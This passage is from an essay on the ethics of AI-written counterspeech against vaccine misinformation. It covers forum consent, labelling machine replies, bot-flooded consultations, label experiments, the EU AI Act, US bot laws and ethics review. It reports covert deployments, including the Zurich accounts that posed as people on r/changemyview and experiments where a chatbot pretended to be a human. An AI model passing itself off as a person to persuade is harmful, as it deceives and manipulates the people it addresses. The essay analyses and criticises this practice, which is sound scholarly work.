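Hurst compares a forum to a school, where researchers ask the administration before they start. She says the rule requiring consent from a community's authority was first meant for rural communities, and that moderators are in a similar position to those authorities because they have taken on the duty of protecting the forum. The moderators of r/changemyview told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, and they keep a list of studies the forum has taken part in.

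An experiment on a forum needs the moderators' permission, because they run the forum and can refuse on its behalf. Their permission does not amount to members' consent, so the team must also tell the people who get the replies. The team could ask moderators to announce the study before it begins and let members exclude their accounts. The Coalition also lists CivilServant, a project in which communities lead experiments themselves, as an example of good practice.

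The objection from public health is that the moderators of a forum full of vaccine rumours will always refuse permission, so the places with the most misinformation become the hardest to study. This is a real problem, but researchers can reduce it by recruiting individual members elsewhere, with their consent, or by analysing what people post. A refusal stops only the experiment, and doctors can still join the forum and argue under their own names if its rules allow it.

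### Four designs, from least to most intrusive

| Design | What happens to people | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to collected posts, never sent | Researchers use their words | Whether raters find the replies accurate, polite and convincing |
| Consenting participants | They agree to read or discuss replies | Whether beliefs change, and for how long |
| Labelled replies, with the forum's agreement | They get a reply they did not ask for and can see what it is | Whether replies work on people who never volunteered |
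| Covert replies | They get a reply and a false idea of who sent it | How people respond to a hidden machine |

The order reflects how far researchers reach into people's lives, not how much they wrong them. A volunteer who argues with a chatbot for ten minutes gives up more time than someone whose post is collected, but the volunteer has agreed to it. Collecting posts can also hurt people. Researchers at Liverpool John Moores University and elsewhere retracted a study based on Reddit posts after it distressed the community it described, according to Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?*.

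Experiments with consenting participants also need checking. The journal *Science* flagged the best-known of them, in which a chatbot reduced belief in conspiracy theories, because the paper and its published analysis used different criteria. A reanalysis gave results of similar size and significance, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. The researchers had the raw data and could correct the error openly, but the results of the Zurich experiment will probably never get such a check.

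A health team should move down the table only when the design above cannot answer its question. The first two designs can show whether the team's replies are accurate and whether they change anyone's mind. None of the three counterspeech projects had established whether replies changed the minds of the people who wrote the posts. The third design is worth the effort once a system does well in the first two, because volunteers are not typical of forum users and a reply on a forum has to compete for attention with everything else on the page.

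Only covert replies show directly how people behave when they don't know a machine is arguing with them. Researchers worried about propaganda have good reason to want to know this, but they can learn a good deal from the campaigns that platforms catch. Jaidka and Ahmed studied the Zurich comments this way, without having to deceive anyone.

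## Telling people that a machine is answering them

A health team that gives up on covert replies still has to decide what to tell people. Disclosure means telling a recipient that a message comes from a machine and, where relevant, who runs it and why. A team can disclose five separate facts, and it can easily reveal some while hiding others:

- A machine is speaking. The mother in the support forum may spend an hour describing her son's seizure to someone she thinks is listening. She might write nothing to a program, but she can make that choice only if she knows.
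- A particular organisation runs it. A paragraph on vaccine safety deserves different scrutiny if it comes from a hospital, a vaccine manufacturer or a political campaign. Readers also need to know whom to complain to when a reply is wrong.
- Its purpose is to change the reader's mind. People read advertisements more warily than timetables, and a reply built to persuade is closer to an advertisement even if everything in it is true.
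- It drew on certain sources. A link lets readers check a claim without having to trust the machine or its owner.
- It used certain information about the reader. If the system has read the mother's other posts, she should know why the reply seems to understand her so well. A team that would be embarrassed to disclose a detail shouldn't give it to the model.

All of this fits into a short notice. A health service replying to the mother could add: "Automated reply from the county health service. We run this account to correct false claims about vaccines. A program wrote this from your post alone, using the two pages linked below. To reach a nurse or stop these replies, send us a message." That takes 43 of the 120 words that the Texas prompt allows. If space is short, the reply itself should still state that a machine wrote it and name its operator and sources, because everyone in the thread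 sees the reply and few will open the account's profile.

### Bots that pass for a crowd

Labelling machines also matters to people other than the one who gets the reply. Between October and December 2023, the British government asked the public about smoking and vaping, including whether to restrict disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses and concluded that bots had sent 90,835 of them, according to its *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024). The responses it attributed to bots did not follow the path that a person filling in the form would take, and many were duplicates that arrived rapidly from a small number of internet addresses.

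The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) describes an analysis by Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore. Almost all the bot responses opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) reports their calculation that 81.3% of respondents would have appeared to oppose the restrictions if officials had counted every response as genuine. Among the responses officials accepted, 79.6% were in favour.

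Maani and Gilmore could not find out who sent the responses, and the health department did not release enough data for them to check its method. Nothing shows that language models were involved, since a simple script can tick boxes. The flagged responses contained no written argument, so they could mislead only because anyone reading the totals would assume that each response came from a person.

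Readers probably treat a vaccine thread a little like a vote, so ten replies from ten apparent parents suggest to them that most parents agree. A health team that ran a dozen accounts with invented identities, as the Zurich researchers did, would create a false impression of agreement even if every medical claim was accurate. If one labelled account posted all ten replies, readers could see that they came from a single source.

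Supporters of tobacco control may have used bots as well. The Washington Examiner's *FDA hit with bot-generated wave of fake comments on flavored vapor products* reports a watchdog group's finding that a bot sent the US Food and Drug Administration at least 255,000 anti-vaping comments in four days. Tobacco Reporter's *Spam flavor* (2018) says that three of the four comment templates copied language from a letter by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. Anyone could have copied that letter, so this doesn't show who sent the comments. Meanwhile, the agency had not published any of the hundreds of thousands of comments in its queue, which presumably included some from real people.

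Once people expect bots, they start to suspect that other people are bots too. After a report claimed that bots were promoting vaping, angry e-cigarette users gathered under the hashtag #NotABot, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Fight Over Vaping “Bots” Is Blazing While E-Cigarette Bans Loom*. Covert machine replies about vaccines could likewise lead forum members to dismiss a worried father as a troll's bot and a real nurse as a government bot.

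The British consultation also shows how officials can use information about who is behind a message. Every respondent had to declare any links to the tobacco industry, and 307 declared them. The government summarised their views but did not consider them when it set policy. It did not ask about links to vaping companies, which had at least as much at stake in a ban on disposable vapes.

Labels cannot stop whoever sent the 90,835 responses, because people who want to deceive won't label their machines. Technical barriers have a different drawback, which Azzurra Moores of the think tank Demos described when she said of the consultation that every barrier to bots also makes it harder for real people to take part. Still, a health service that always labels its machines can deny that an unlabelled account is one of its own.

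### Whether labels weaken corrections

The main objection to labelling is that it may make true corrections less effective. A label does harm if a parent ignores an accurate reply because it begins with the word "automated" and the child then catches measles.

Earlier studies of how people respond to messages labeled as AI-written have had mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people liked GPT-3's vaccine messages less when they were labeled as coming from an AI than from human authorities such as the CDC. Other studies in the survey found that AI labels had little or no negative effect. How much people like a message is a poor guide to whether it changes their minds, so experiments that measure beliefs before and after people read the message are more useful.

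Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, had GPT-4o write a message supporting each of four American policy proposals, such as letting colleges pay athletes. They showed 1,601 people one message each and randomly told them that an expert AI model had written it, that a human policy expert had written it, or nothing about its source. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.7 points out of 100.

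*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 955 people each named a conspiracy theory or another poorly supported claim that they believed. Each person had a two-round chat with GPT-4o, which argued against the belief. The researchers told some that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an "expert". Belief fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 for the other claims.

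The newest of these experiments is also the closest to vaccine counterspeech. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 people in the United States and Britain with negative attitudes to the Covid-19 vaccine, and had them debate Claude Sonnet 4 about a Covid-19 conspiracy theory they believed. Some knew that it was an AI. The researchers told others that they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and used artificial delays, spelling mistakes and office hours to make this believable. A control group chatted with the model about the fire service instead. The table shows how much the AI label changed the effect in each experiment.

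| Experiment | AI label compared with | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | +0.1 | −1.7 to +2.0 |
| Gallegos and colleagues | A human policy expert | −1.0 | −2.9 to +0.8 |
| Boissin and colleagues | An "expert" | No reliable difference | Not reported |
| Ballot and colleagues | A student, journalist or trainee social worker | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 |

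Only Gallegos and colleagues compared labeling a message with leaving it unlabeled, which is the choice a health service faces. The label did not measurably reduce persuasion, but they had deliberately chosen policies on which few people hold firm views, and their label, "expert AI model", is flattering. Older participants shifted their views about 3 points less when they thought an AI had written the message than when they thought a human had.

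Boissin and colleagues' comparison is weaker because "expert" doesn't clearly mean a person. In comments afterwards, only 45% of participants in the "expert" group clearly described a human, and 21% suspected an AI. The researchers also cite a working paper that found the opposite, with corrections working better when people believed a human expert had written them.

Ballot and colleagues had predicted that the AI label would help because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. Belief fell by 7.1 points with the AI label and by about 12.9 with the false human label, while it rose slightly in the control group. This result is more credible because it contradicts their prediction. But they dropped 87 people from the human-label group who doubted that they were talking to a human. As they acknowledge, the roughly 180 who remained may have been the most gullible. If the 87 had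 not changed their minds at all, the average fall for everyone given the human label would have been about 8.7 points, not far above the 7.1 for the AI label.

Labelling a reply as machine-written probably does little to weaken its effect on subjects that people don't care about much, but it may weaken the effect on vaccine sceptics, whom a counterspeech team most wants to reach. Ballot and colleagues suspect that people are more careful about the source when the subject is health, and that opinion of chatbots had worsened by the time of their study.

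### What would follow if labels did cost something

Ballot and colleagues found that 18% of people who believed they were talking to a person had fallen below the midpoint of the belief scale by the end of the debate, compared with 12% of those who knew it was an AI. If these figures are right, labeling the AI would mean about six fewer people in every hundred falling below the midpoint, although the difference was not statistically significant.

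We can't conclude that the label leads to deaths, because people can give up a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 without getting vaccinated. In the trial by Sehgal and colleagues, parents who talked to a chatbot about HPV reported no more vaccinations than those who got no message. Supporters of covert replies can argue that an effect too small for that trial to detect could still matter across millions of readers. That is possible, but it justifies deceiving people much less than a known number of deaths would.

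The advantage of hiding the machine also lasts only until people find out. If discovery cancelled the whole effect, covert replies would do worse than labelled ones once 45% of recipients had found out (12.9 × 0.55 ≈ 7.1). If discovery also moved people equally far in the opposite direction, this would happen at about 22%. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, nearly a third of those who heard the story doubted it within three rounds of chat, despite the spelling mistakes. People in paid studies may be unusually suspicious, since no member of r/changemyview ever said they suspected the Zurich accounts.

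The same model wrote the arguments under both labels, with the same instructions, so the extra effect came from what people believed about the speaker. People rated the supposed human as more neutral, which seemed to explain part of the difference. But the supposed human was a program instructed to argue against them, and an influence that disappears when people learn how it works looks like manipulation.

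Some extra caution towards a persuasive machine is sensible, because readers of a short comment usually can't check whether its argument is sound, and the same models raise belief in false theories when someone instructs them to. A defender might object, with some justification, that people who ignore a sound argument because a machine wrote it are reasoning badly out of a bias against machines.

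A health service that worries about the drawbacks of a label has honest ways to reduce them. A nurse could read each draft, correct it and post it under her own name. At three minutes a reply, she could post 20 an hour, which is slower than a program but faster than writing each one from scratch. The service could also test different notices on volunteers, since a label that names a familiar local clinic may work better than a bare "AI-generated". The studies by Gallegos, Boissin and Ballot did not include such a test.

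*Persuasion with Large Language Models* mentions research in which matching messages to readers' personalities seemed to remove most of the penalty for admitting that an AI wrote them. This approach is more dubious, because a team using it on a forum would have to profile people from their posts and then disclose the profiling too.

Telling people who operates a language model may reduce its persuasiveness more than telling them it is a machine. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which people led to see a model as politically biased found it less persuasive and were less willing to have their opinions challenged by AI again. Some American parents would presumably react the same way to a reply from a federal agency. That is a reason for the agency to let someone else answer them, perhaps a local doctor or a professional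 society, but not a reason to hide its name.

### Tone and trust in false answers

People who know they are talking to a machine may still trust it too much. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), from Pennsylvania State University, describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant, so the participants already knew they were talking to a machine. Each person sent it one question from a prepared list and got a false answer, in either a very conversational style or a plainer one.

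People found the false answers more credible in the conversational style. One false answer claimed that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy, and Liao said that people trusted even this claim more when it came from a very conversational AI.

The researchers also varied what came with the answer. Some people saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong, some had to click a button to check it before continuing, some could click if they wanted to, and the rest got nothing. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked to check. Nearly half of those given the choice clicked. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, though this does not apply to people who had to click. The university's account gives no effect sizes.

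These results matter for the Texas system because its last step rewrites each reply to make it more polite. Politeness is not quite the same as a conversational style, but a warm and fluent reply would probably also make an error more believable. The system's prompt asks for two or three references, which help only if readers follow them. A link to the exact passage that supports the claim is much easier to check than the name of the WHO. Since a forum comment can't make anyone click a link, most readers will judge the reply by its tone. A team should be stricter about accuracy when that tone is warm.

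### The European rules

In the European Union, some disclosure is now a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, began to apply on 2 August 2026, as Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026) explains. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) adds that its duties hold whatever risk class a system falls into. Two of them matter most for a reply tool:

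- A provider, meaning whoever develops a system and puts it into service under their own name, must design it so that people who interact with it directly learn that it is an AI. The exception is where this would be obvious to a reasonably attentive person.
- A deployer, meaning whoever uses a system, must disclose that AI generated a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This duty lapses if a person reviews the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it.

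Providers must also mark generated text in a form that software can detect. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and gave generative systems already on the market until 2 December to comply, a grace period that has just ended. The amendment did not change the other duties in Article 50, only its paragraph on codes of practice. According to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the European Commission has published guidelines on the article, and there is a voluntary code for marking AI content.

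Article 50 requires that people be told they are dealing with AI, but not who runs it, what it is meant to achieve, which sources it used or what it has inferred about them. The GDPR covers some of this, since anyone who collects personal data must normally say who they are and why they want it.

A health agency that builds a reply tool and lets it post automatically is both provider and deployer. Vaccination is clearly a matter of public interest, so the agency has to label the text, and if the tool answers follow-up questions, the agency must also tell people that a machine is responding. It is less clear whether a single comment under a post counts as direct interaction. If a nurse reviews every reply and the agency takes responsibility for them, it may publish the text without an AI label. That seems reasonable if she really reads them, but a nurse who approves 200 replies an hour has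 only 18 seconds for each.

The Act has two exemptions that a university might use. The first covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The second covers research and testing before a system goes into service, but not testing in real-world conditions. The July amendment changed neither. A team that scores replies to collected posts in its own laboratory, as Anik and colleagues did, is therefore outside the Act. A team that posts replies on a live forum cannot rely on the second exemption.

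That team might still argue that it built its bot solely for research. The argument is weak if the team hopes to give the tool to a health service later. It would be stronger for an experiment like the Zurich one, where nobody planned a product. The Act also defines real-world testing partly by its aim of checking whether a system meets the Act's requirements, so a lawyer could claim that an experiment on persuasion doesn't count as real-world testing. Even if that claim succeeded, the team would still be subject to data-protection law and its ethics board.

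A volunteer who runs someone else's reply tool in their spare time is probably exempt, because the Act's duties for deployers don't apply to people acting in a purely personal capacity. But a volunteer who builds a bot from a free model such as Llama and runs it under their own name seems to count as a provider, and that exemption doesn't cover providers. The Act also exempts free and open-source systems, but not those that fall under Article 50. Building a bot would therefore bring more legal duties than running someone else's, even if the replies were identical.

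The Act also applies to providers based outside the EU if they put systems into service there, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It is unclear whether a bot run from Texas is in service in the EU because Europeans read the subreddit where it posts.

### American bot laws

American state laws on bots are much narrower. California's, which took effect in July 2019, bans using a bot to mislead someone in the state about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the message in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. It applies to platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, which would include Reddit. Clearly disclosing the bot is enough to comply.

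A reply that corrects a false claim about measles doesn't sell anything or affect an election, so the law would not require a health agency, a university or a volunteer to label it. That could change if Californians were about to vote on vaccine requirements for schools and the replies defended those requirements, because the replies might then be an attempt to influence the vote.

Laws in other states mostly deal with business. Maine's 2025 law bars companies from using chatbots that a reasonable customer could mistake for a person unless they disclose that the chatbot isn't human. Utah's 2024 law, amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose that it is using AI if a customer clearly asks. Utah is stricter with licensed professions such as medicine, so a clinic whose bot gave patients medical advice might have to disclose it without being asked. A volunteer who answers strangers' vaccine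 posts with an unlabelled bot would break none of these laws, though doing so on r/changemyview would break that forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments.

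## What research ethics boards review and what they leave out

Bot laws govern how a machine presents itself, while research ethics boards decide whether a study on people should take place. In the United States, a project needs a board's review only if it meets a legal definition.

The definition comes from the Common Rule, the main part of Title 45, Part 46 of the Code of Federal Regulations. *Protection of Human Subjects*, in the government's online edition (eCFR), gives the text as of June 2026. The rule covers research that federal departments carry out, fund or regulate. Many universities apply it to all their research, but a company or volunteer privately funding a counterspeech project may not need a board's review.

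### The American test

1. Is the activity research? The rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge. Journalism about particular people does not count, and neither does monitoring that a public health authority needs to track disease or other threats to health.
2. Does it involve a human subject? This means a living individual about whom a researcher obtains information. The researcher must either get the information by interacting with the person or intervening in their surroundings, and then use it, or else obtain, use or generate identifiable private information.
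3. Is it exempt? The exemptions cover several kinds of low-risk study, including many surveys and new uses of existing information that is publicly available.
4. If it is not exempt, does it meet the conditions for approval? The board checks that the study keeps risks to subjects low and reasonable in relation to the benefits, selects people fairly, protects their privacy, and gets their consent unless the board waives it.

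Information is private if people can reasonably expect that nobody is observing or recording them, or if they gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect that it will not be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out whose it is.

A single experienced board member can review a minimal-risk study if its type is on a federal list. That person can ask for changes but cannot reject the study. Other studies go to a meeting of the board, which must have at least five members, including one whose main concerns lie outside science and one with no other tie to the institution. A study with no human subjects gets neither kind of review, so "not human subjects research" means that the federal rule does not apply, not that the board found the study ethical.

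### Collecting posts and sending replies

Suppose the Texas team collected its posts as before and then began answering people on Reddit. Collecting the posts is research, but it involves no interaction, so the people who wrote them are human subjects only if their posts are identifiable and private. A post on r/DebateVaccines is not private. The mother in the support forum might reasonably have expected only other parents to read her post, but anyone could open the page, so most boards would probably call it public.

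Even if a board considered her post private, the project could be exempt, because one exemption covers identifiable private information that is publicly available. Information can be both private and publicly available, since something a person expected to stay private can still end up in public. Another exemption covers researchers who record information without identifying anyone and do not contact the people concerned or try to re-identify them. A team that plans to reply to those people could not use that exemption.

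A research team that replies to people in a forum is communicating with them and changing what they see there. If the team also records whether recipients answer, delete their posts or change their minds, the recipients are human subjects. The exemption for harmless behavioural experiments covers only adults who agree beforehand, and it allows deception only if they have also agreed to being misled. The exemption for observing public behaviour does not fit a study that changes the behaviour it observes. A board would therefore have to review the study, and the team would need consent or a waiver.

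A team that posts replies to misinformation and records nothing about the recipients may not count as having human subjects, and a county health service that posts them as routine work is not doing research. The recipients get the same messages whether or not anyone is measuring the effects, but a board protects them only when someone is. It would make more sense for an institution to ask for review whenever its staff plan to send unrequested health messages, whether or not they intend to publish.

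### When annotators are human subjects

Researchers interact with annotators and use the information they produce, so whether annotators are human subjects depends on whether that information is about them. Kaushik, Lipton and London (2022), in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, distinguish between information *from* a worker and information *about* a worker. Someone who labels the parts of speech in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. A member of the research team could do the same job without being considered a subject of the study.

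Annotators become subjects when researchers study how they behave. Kaushik and colleagues describe an experiment in which one group of crowdworkers earned 15 cents for each question they wrote about a passage, and a second group earned the same plus 15 cents for each question that a model answered wrongly. The researchers compared what the two groups wrote, so their results were partly about the workers. In another study, people each wrote seven true statements and seven lies, and the researchers analysed how the lies varied with the writer's age and gender.

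Counterspeech projects use people both as sources of information and as research subjects. The five people who labelled Reddit posts for Anik and colleagues supplied information about the posts. Those who said which reply they preferred are harder to classify, because their preferences are facts about themselves, but the team used them to judge the replies. The two vaccine-hesitant raters hired by Dhanuka and colleagues seem to be subjects, because the researchers chose them for their attitudes and used their reactions to stand in for those of other hesitant people.

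The case for treating raters as human subjects is clearer in the study by Song and colleagues. They gave potential raters a short health literacy test, chose two people with low scores, two with middling scores and two with high scores, and used this information to interpret their ratings. They apparently regarded the raters as human subjects too, since they paid them $10 an hour "in accordance with ethical guidelines for human-subject research", although the Common Rule sets no rate of pay.

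Research on raters who count as subjects will often be exempt if the team records their answers without identifying them. But the exemption for behavioural experiments also requires that the researcher has no reason to expect people to find the task offensive or embarrassing. A team that shows raters a hundred posts mocking people who died of Covid-19 would have trouble meeting that requirement.

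According to Kaushik and colleagues, some institutions treat every crowdworker in machine learning as a human subject, while others treat almost none that way. Treating them all as subjects would be excessive, since it would require consent procedures even for labelling photographs of birds. But researchers in human-computer interaction commonly seek review before they collect data from annotators, so the burden must be manageable.

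Kaushik and colleagues also found a loophole. One team can collect labels along with details about the workers, publish an anonymised version and analyse only the labels. Another team can then download the file and study the workers. Under some institutions' policies neither project needs review, although a single team doing both would need it. A vaccine dataset that listed each annotator's labels beside their politics could easily be used this way. Zaghouani has good scientific reasons for recommending that researchers publish individual labels, so it seems better to tell annotators about such uses beforehand than to withhold the labels.

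Even when annotators fall outside the definition, a team can still ask its board to look at the task, as Friedman and colleagues did.

### Four studies of public posts

Four studies from 2026 all analysed material that strangers had posted in public, and none contacted the people who posted it. Their papers report four different outcomes:

| Study | Material | Reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Balloli and colleagues | TikTok videos about pregnancy | A board reviewed it and declared it exempt |
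| *What Parents Can See* | Reddit posts by teenagers and parents about AI companions | A board reviewed and approved it |
| *r/ADHD* | Reddit posts about ADHD and managing time | Not human subjects research, with no board named |
| Mehjabin and colleagues | Reddit posts about burnout | Not subject to review, with no board named |

Risk does not explain the differences. The TikTok study went to a board, although its median creator had 112,000 followers, and people with that large an audience resemble the politician more than the mother in the support forum. Mehjabin and colleagues' study did not go to a board, although its task was more sensitive. Their ethics statement acknowledges that they inferred something about the mental health of people who had not agreed to it.

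Part of the explanation is that the rule offers two routes to nearly the same result. A researcher can argue that public posts are not private, so there are no human subjects, or that there are human subjects but the public-information exemption applies. *r/ADHD* takes the first route and cites the federal definition. Mehjabin and colleagues say they needed no review because they reused public data and did not interact with anyone. The lack of interaction bears on whether there were human subjects, while reusing public data sounds more like grounds for the exemption.

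It matters which of these they meant because it affects who decides. Kaushik and colleagues write that a board must certify every exemption. The provision they cite mentions only exemptions that require a limited review, so this may overstate the law. But the federal Office for Human Research Protections advises institutions not to leave the decision to the researchers, who have an interest in the answer.

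Local caution probably explains the rest. *What Parents Can See* came from Boston Children's Hospital, where staff are presumably used to asking a board about anything that involves minors. The rule did not clearly require approval, because the exemption for publicly available information also applies to data about children. The paper may also use "approved" loosely. A board reviewed another study of teenagers and companion chatbots on Reddit and decided it was not human subjects research.

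Another question is whether these posts contain *identifiable* information. The rule requires federal agencies to re-examine that term at least every four years with experts in re-identification, and to list technologies that can generate identifiable private information. A researcher who can use a language model to name a pseudonymous poster for a few dollars can readily find out much more than was possible when the current text was adopted in 2017. A board might therefore ask whether labelling someone's posts with symptoms of burnout generates private information about a person the researcher could identify.

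Readers should therefore be careful what they infer from a paper's ethics statement. "Exempt" usually means that somebody checked a few legal conditions, not that a board weighed the harm to the people studied. A study without board review is not necessarily careless, and *r/ADHD* protected its sources better than many reviewed studies do. A determination covers only the plan the researchers described, so a team told that collecting posts involves no human subjects has to ask again before replying to the people who wrote them.

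The linguist Emily Bender, in *Incorporating ethical considerations directly in to the peer review process*, gives three reasons why boards miss much research on language. The people affected often do not meet the definition of a human subject, not all of the work takes place at federally funded universities, and researchers at those universities often skip review. The ethics statement by Anik and colleagues does not show whether any of these reasons applies. They could have made this clear in one sentence reporting whether a board had considered the posts and the annotators.

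### Misuse and other effects on outsiders

Under the Common Rule, a board weighing risks should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If the Texas team asked for approval to test its replies, the board could ask whether they might frighten or mislead the volunteers. It should not refuse approval because somebody might later adapt the system to spread false claims about vaccines.

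There are good reasons for this limit. A board knows the study it is reviewing, but its members have no special skill in predicting what other people will do with the results. Almost any finding about persuasion could help a propagandist, so a board that took misuse into account could stop nearly all research on the subject, including research on how to resist propaganda.

The limit also protects researchers from their board's politics. American vaccine policy has changed sharply since January 2026. Without the limit, a board at a public university could block a study of vaccine counterspeech because its members, or the state's politicians, disliked the policy the study might support. A board with the opposite views could block a study of vaccine injuries. Participants also need somebody whose main job is to protect them, and a board would find that job harder if it were also debating the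 future of public opinion.

The criticism is strongest for research that produces a working tool. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, the same model spread false beliefs about as well as it corrected them, which shows that misuse is possible. Someone could misuse published software the day it appears. Releasing a program also may not count as "applying knowledge", since the researchers release it themselves and can decide not to.

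The rule also treats benefits and harms unequally. A board must count the importance of the knowledge a study is likely to produce as a reason to approve it. A team can therefore argue that its replies will eventually help public health, while the board has to ignore the possibility that the same software will later harm it.

Harm to bystanders is also mostly outside the board's remit, because the conditions for approval concern risks to subjects. If a covert experiment made members of a support forum stop trusting one another, most of the people harmed would never have received one of its replies. The rule does let a board invite outside experts, who cannot vote, and a vaccine forum moderator could usefully advise it on such effects.

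I would keep the limit on boards and have someone else review the risk of misuse. The Common Rule already allows this, because university officials may turn down a study that the board has approved. Stanford has used a separate panel for some AI grants since 2020. Applicants describe the risks to society and how they will reduce them, and the university releases the money only after the panel has reviewed their answers. A similar panel could decide which parts of a counterspeech system a research team should publish.

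### Advice and data protection in Zurich

An American ethics board can refuse a study, and university officials cannot overrule the refusal. At the University of Zurich, the committee could only advise, and the researchers who ran a study on r/changemyview went ahead despite its doubts. Advisory review leaves responsibility with the people who run the study, and a committee may raise doubts more freely when it has no veto. But advisory review does little to restrain researchers convinced that their work is too important to wait.

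Switzerland's Human Research Act requires an ethics committee to approve studies of human disease, including studies of prevention. The law does not cover experiments with arguments about housing or dangerous dogs, but it might well cover one with replies about measles vaccination. A Zurich team could therefore need permission for the health version of a study that it could run on other topics against its committee's advice.

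Data protection is overseen separately from research ethics, so the canton's data-protection commissioner could have investigated the profiling of Reddit users whatever the ethics committee thought of it. In the EU, public universities must appoint a data-protection officer and consult that officer when they formally assess a project's risks to people's data. The officer cannot forbid the project, but the national regulator can order the university to stop processing the data.

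Under the GDPR, a European team has to justify collecting the mother's post before it considers replying to her, whereas the American test usually lets such collection through. However, a data-protection officer mainly asks whether the team handles her data lawfully, and could be satisfied with a project whose replies were manipulative. The team needs an ethics committee to review the replies for manipulation, and the committee's favourable opinion does not make the data collection lawful.

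### Guidance for research on the internet and infodemics

The Association of Internet Researchers, an international scholarly society, has published ethics guidelines since 2002, and its members approved the third version in 2019. Researchers who follow them consider ethical questions at each stage of a project, from planning to publication, instead of asking once whether the project legally involves human subjects. Under the guidelines, people's expectations of privacy matter even in public places, and researchers owe more protection to more vulnerable people.

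This approach treats the politician and the mother in the support forum differently, which the American test rarely does. The guidelines also cover the safety of researchers, including those who read distressing material. Their weakness is that nobody checks the answers, so a careless team can simply state that it followed the guidelines.

Guidance specific to infodemics is newer. In 2023 Lotto and colleagues wrote that researchers who track health misinformation on social media had no specific guidelines, and proposed five principles: beneficence, nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, equity and efficiency. Equity is a useful addition for a counterspeech team because it means considering who the team's replies don't reach. People without internet access won't see a reply on Reddit, so Lotto and colleagues suggest also using what researchers learn online in offline health campaigns. Their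 advice on avoiding harm is more limited. They recommend collecting only public data, which would not have protected the mother.

The WHO published its own guidance on social listening in April 2025. Three members of IBME, the biomedical ethics institute at the University of Zurich, were lead writers (IBME, 2025). The blog post *Social listening in infodemic management for public health emergencies* (2025) reports that the guidance defines social listening as "any form of data collection and analysis activity" across social and traditional media. The guidance addresses governments and agencies as well as individuals, which matters because a health ministry that monitors vaccine rumours is usually not doing research under the American definition, so no board would review its work.

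By that definition, social listening includes collecting and sorting posts but not answering them. A counterspeech team can use the guidance for the first two tasks but will need other guidance for its replies.

The review by Germani and colleagues that informed the WHO's work centres on community engagement, education and inclusiveness as ways to build trust and make the work more effective. The evidence for effectiveness is limited, since only five of the 103 publications in the review were experiments and 45 were theoretical. Linking ethics to effectiveness is also risky because the two can conflict, as Ballot and colleagues' results on AI labels suggest. A health agency that valued honesty only because it builds trust would have a reason to be dishonest whenever it expected not to be caught.

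## What conferences require of authors

Much research on language never goes before a research ethics board, but nearly all of it goes through a conference. Computer science conferences review and publish full papers, as journals do in other fields. Their organisers can therefore ask about pay, consent and misuse even when no board has, and can reject a paper if the answers are bad enough.

Conferences can reject a paper only late in a project. By the time a team submits a paper on vaccine counterspeech, it has collected the posts and paid the annotators, and it may have put the dataset online. Rejecting the paper undoes none of that. The Zurich team's results from r/changemyview spread widely even though the researchers gave up on publishing them.

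The present rules go back to 2021, when NeurIPS introduced a checklist for authors. That year NAACL, a conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), required a reproducibility checklist and added an ethics review with questions about privacy and harm. The programme chairs of NAACL 2022 then merged both checklists and a third, on the use of data, into the Responsible NLP Checklist. ACL Rolling Review, which runs peer review for ACL conferences, now has authors fill it in when they submit a paper.

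### From the checklist to an ethics reviewer

The checklist has 18 questions in five groups. Authors who answer "yes" must name the section that contains the information. Those who answer "no" must explain why or supply what is missing. Authors can also mark a question as not applicable. ACL Rolling Review rejects papers without review if the authors systematically leave out both the section numbers and the reasons, but a "no" with a reason is not grounds for rejection.

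Reviewers and editors can flag a paper that raises ethical concerns, giving a reason. At ACL conferences, ethics chairs screen flagged papers and send those that need closer study to ethics reviewers. NeurIPS (2026) sends flagged papers to an ethics committee, whose comments go to the authors and the ordinary reviewers. The ethics reviewers there cannot reject a paper, but the programme chairs can in extreme cases, however good the science is.

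Reviewers should respond to most problems by requesting changes. At NeurIPS, authors cannot submit a revised paper while answering reviewers, so they can only promise to fix a problem. The fix appears in the final version, after the conference accepts the paper.

In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) try to reduce the number of flags. Most had arrived with no justification, or with one such as "None", and each took up the ethics chairs' time. Under the guidelines, these features do not justify a full ethics review by themselves:

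- The study uses human annotators.
- The dataset deals with a sensitive subject such as misinformation.
- The paper lacks an ethics section.
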